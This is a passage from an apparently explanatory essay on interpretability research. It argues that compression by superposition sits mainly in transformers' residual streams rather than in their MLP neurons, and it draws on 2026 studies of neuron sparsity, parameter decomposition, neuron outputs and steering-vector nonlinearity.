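Experiments that change the stream's width leave the neurons as they are. In autumn 2026, several researchers studied the neurons directly and concluded that they are much less crowded than the field had assumed. If the researchers are right, the compression that Elhage and colleagues expected could occur in the stream but be largely absent from the MLP layers that write to it.

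Much of the older evidence for crowding came from polysemantic neurons, which respond to inputs that seem unrelated. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is only one possible explanation for it. For example, "French" might add 1 to each of two neurons, while "code" adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so two neurons can represent them without superposition.

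### An argument for compression in the stream only

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The claim applies only to well-trained models that are short of parameters, because a model with spare capacity doesn't have to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons for it.

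The residual stream needs compression more than an MLP layer does, because it carries the results of every earlier layer, while an MLP layer only has to hold what it is computing at that moment.

Another argument is that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise. In the earlier example, with a width of 4,096 and 50 active features out of a million, interference of 0.11 produced about 3 false alarms per token. If the neurons added independent noise of the same size, the total noise would rise to 0.16 and the false alarms to about 700 per token.

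A model could remove some of this noise by correcting errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile, because neurons that clean up old features are not available to compute new ones. Some correction may happen anyway, since small changes to a language model's stream have less effect in some directions than in others.

None of this contradicts Adler and Shavit's theorems, which are about what a network could compute in superposition, not what training produces.

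### Counting the live components

The measurement comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which Linsefors co-wrote. The method splits every weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A neuron's weights already have this form, with one piece in the matrix that reads the stream and another in the matrix that writes to it. The pieces the method finds can differ from these and span many neurons.

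Training favours sets of pieces in which only a few matter on any one token. The others must be removable, wholly or partly and in any combination, without changing the model's output. To enforce this, training searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a model with 67 million parameters, four layers and a width of 768. In the web version of the paper, they report that 9,972 of the 38,912 available pieces were live, meaning that their average importance was above one in a million. The model has 12,288 neurons, so Linsefors's statement holds for the model as a whole. It holds comfortably, because the 9,972 include attention and count the two MLP matrices separately.

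| Layer | Live pieces, attention included | Neurons | Pieces that matter on an average token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 3,072 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 3,072 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 3,072 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 3,072 | 92.0 |

In layer 1, attention accounts for 386 of the live pieces, which leaves 462 for an MLP with 3,072 neurons. Layers 0 and 3 have more live pieces than neurons, but one piece per neuron in each of the two MLP matrices would already make 6,144. The number of live pieces stayed about the same when Bushnaq and colleagues gave the method between half and four times as many pieces, so the number available did not limit it.

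However, the decomposition leaves out part of what the model learned. The original model had a loss of 2.71, but when only the pieces marked as important were active, the loss was between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8–12% of its training compute. If the missing part consists of rare facts, each could need a piece that the method never found, and the true number of pieces could be much higher.

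The pieces marked as unimportant also affect the output more than they should. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination of them, and 40 after 320 steps.

The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of *k*, the number of signals active on one token. By the middle of this model, 63.5 pieces have mattered on average. This is an upper limit on the number of writes, because pieces that only read the stream add nothing to it. If the writes have equal strengths and random directions, their interference is at most √(63.5/768) = 0.29, ignoring the embedding. Unlike in most dictionaries, this *k* was not fixed in advance, although it depends on how heavily training penalises important pieces.

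### The car and the dogs

The older view of neurons comes partly from work by Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah. In 2019, they found a circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which a car feature appeared to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as a way of storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that they misread the circuit, because no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the same shape.

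The essay's main experiment retrains InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In versions that varied 300-fold in size, neurons in smaller networks covered coarser concepts rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, one neuron might respond to cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car.

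This differs from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which gave some features their own dimensions, dropped others, and packed the rest into shared dimensions. Most of those features were statistically independent, so the networks had no broader concept to merge them into. Real data does contain broader concepts, and in the word experiments of Prieto and colleagues, narrow networks grouped related words together.

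The result gives little direct evidence about the residual stream, since the original InceptionV1 doesn't have one. But it removes one reason to expect crowding in other networks.

For language models, Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job.

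According to the essay, much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that start with one meaning and extend to related ones. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explanation is convincing when a researcher can watch the neuron develop during training. It is much harder to rule out for a finished neuron, because people can invent a story that connects most pairs of meanings.

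### How many neurons a token needs

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measures the effect of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

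Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computation can be described as sparsely using neurons as using sparse autoencoder features.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, shows how much the 92.2% depends on the model and on what is counted. Goodfire's experiment left the always-active shared expert untouched. inneratom-ai included it, ranked all the same model's active neurons together, and had to keep 12% of them for the same 2.9% rise in loss. Under Goodfire's own rule, the share kept was about 18%.

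In the same test on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, larger models in the dense families needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

Dividing these numbers by the stream width in each model's configuration gives a measured value for the neuron part of the oversubscription ratio, excluding neurons that are unnecessary for a given token.

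| Model | Width | Layers | Neurons needed per token | Per stream dimension, all layers | Per stream dimension, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 18 | 14,000 | 22 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 62 | 286,000 | 53 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1,024 | 28 | 31,000 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5,120 | 40 | 187,000 | 37 | 0.9 |

In all four models, a single layer needs about one neuron per stream dimension, so the stream has nearly enough dimensions to give each of that layer's neurons its own. The crowding comes from the combined neurons of all the layers. This supports Linsefors's point that the stream needs compression more than the neurons do.

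The neurons cannot all be sending strong, separate signals. If there were 53 equally strong signals per dimension in random directions, the typical interference would be √53, or about 7, times the strength of the signal being read. The models work, so many of these neurons must be weak, cancel one another or write the same thing.

### Neurons that write the same thing

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, supports the last possibility. It examines what neurons add to the output rather than what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B activates on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it adds the token "John" in both cases.

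A neuron writes along one fixed line, so if its output represented two unrelated concepts, it would add both whenever it was active. Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Such a low rate is hard to reconcile with the kind of computational superposition in which each neuron contributes to a random collection of outputs. The figure depends on their tool for interpreting output vectors, which could miss a second concept that it cannot express.

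In experiments that moved neurons' outputs to other layers, an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. If the concept "John" has the same direction in layer 10 as in layer 28, neurons in many layers can add to it, and the stream needs only one direction for all of them. There can then be far fewer distinct directions than neurons.

Recalling a fact seems to depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong, and most of the neurons involved represented concepts related to that fact.

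### Readable neurons and a crowded stream

Neurons can be readable even when the residual stream is crowded. Even if every neuron in GPT-2 small had exactly one meaning, all 36,864 of them would still write to the same 768 dimensions, and a later neuron that should respond to only one of them would also pick up a little of many others. As long as the later neuron's threshold removes this interference, its activations will look like those of a clean detector, even though its input is noisy.

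The results of Tigges and colleagues are consistent with this. Neurons in their model had most of their effect when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Some of the weaker activations in between could be interference that the nonlinearity did not remove. But removing pure interference should lower the loss, and removing the weak activations raised it by 2.9%, so on balance they carry some useful information.

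Even when neurons are readable, the connections between them remain hard to read because interference weights are still present. According to *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Claude 3.5 Haiku has many virtual weights between units that were never active together in millions of tokens. Following the largest weights from readable neurons will therefore turn up connections that the model does not use, such as the one between "IN" and "utions" in the one-layer model.

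The neuron studies thus place the compression in the residual stream rather than in the layers. They do not show how severe it is, because we can infer from a readable neuron only that its interference stays below a threshold, not how far below.

### When the size of a vector changes its meaning

All of these counts assume that a feature is a direction and that the length along that direction gives the feature's strength. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives evidence against relying on this assumption from experiments with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

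Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on the length of the added vector. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered towards a different task, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task. If features were simply directions, a longer vector would strengthen the same feature, and the sum of two vectors would express both features at once.

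Neurons with thresholds can produce both effects. Suppose an added vector raises neuron A's input by 1 per unit of length and neuron B's by 0.5, and A becomes active at an input of 1 and B at an input of 2. At length 2 only A is active, and at length 6 both are. If B's output outweighs A's, the behaviour changes with length. Two vectors can also have an effect together that neither has alone. If each raises a neuron's input by 0.6 and the neuron's threshold is 1, only their sum activates it.

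Thousands of neurons read the stream, so an optimiser has many neuron thresholds to choose from. Hewitt's vectors therefore show that the layers respond to the stream in a strongly nonlinear way, but not that they store different features at different lengths along one direction.

Hewitt anticipates the objection that optimised vectors are unnatural, and sees no reason to call sparse autoencoder directions more natural. For the stream's capacity, a usable criterion of naturalness is whether the model's own layers write such vectors on ordinary text. Researchers could record how long the stream's component along Hewitt's direction gets on such text, and check whether the model's behaviour switches at the same four lengths.

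Storing features by length would also use a crowded stream inefficiently. Suppose a model stores four million features, 50 of them active at a time, in a stream of width 4,096. If each feature has its own direction and a strength of 1, interference is 0.11, and a threshold of 0.5 gives about 12 false alarms per token. If four features instead share each direction at lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, the mean squared length is 7.5, and interference rises to 0.30. Because neighbouring lengths are only 1 apart, one would be mistaken for another about 10% of the time, and about 5% of the million or so inactive directions would be misread as active.

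Using extra directions is much more efficient than using extra length because the number of directions can grow exponentially with the width. Training is therefore unlikely to use length in this way when many features are active at once. The disadvantage of using length is small when only a few features are active, which may be the case in the narrow streams that passed 32 or 40 numbers between layers.

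Hewitt does not claim that every direction is nonlinear, and some may behave as the simple picture predicts. But if a direction can carry several meanings, the number of nearly orthogonal directions is not an upper limit on the number of features. Two of the earlier limits still hold because they make no assumption about what a feature is. The stream's width and precision bound the number of distinct states it can take, and its width bounds the rank of the connections between one layer and another.
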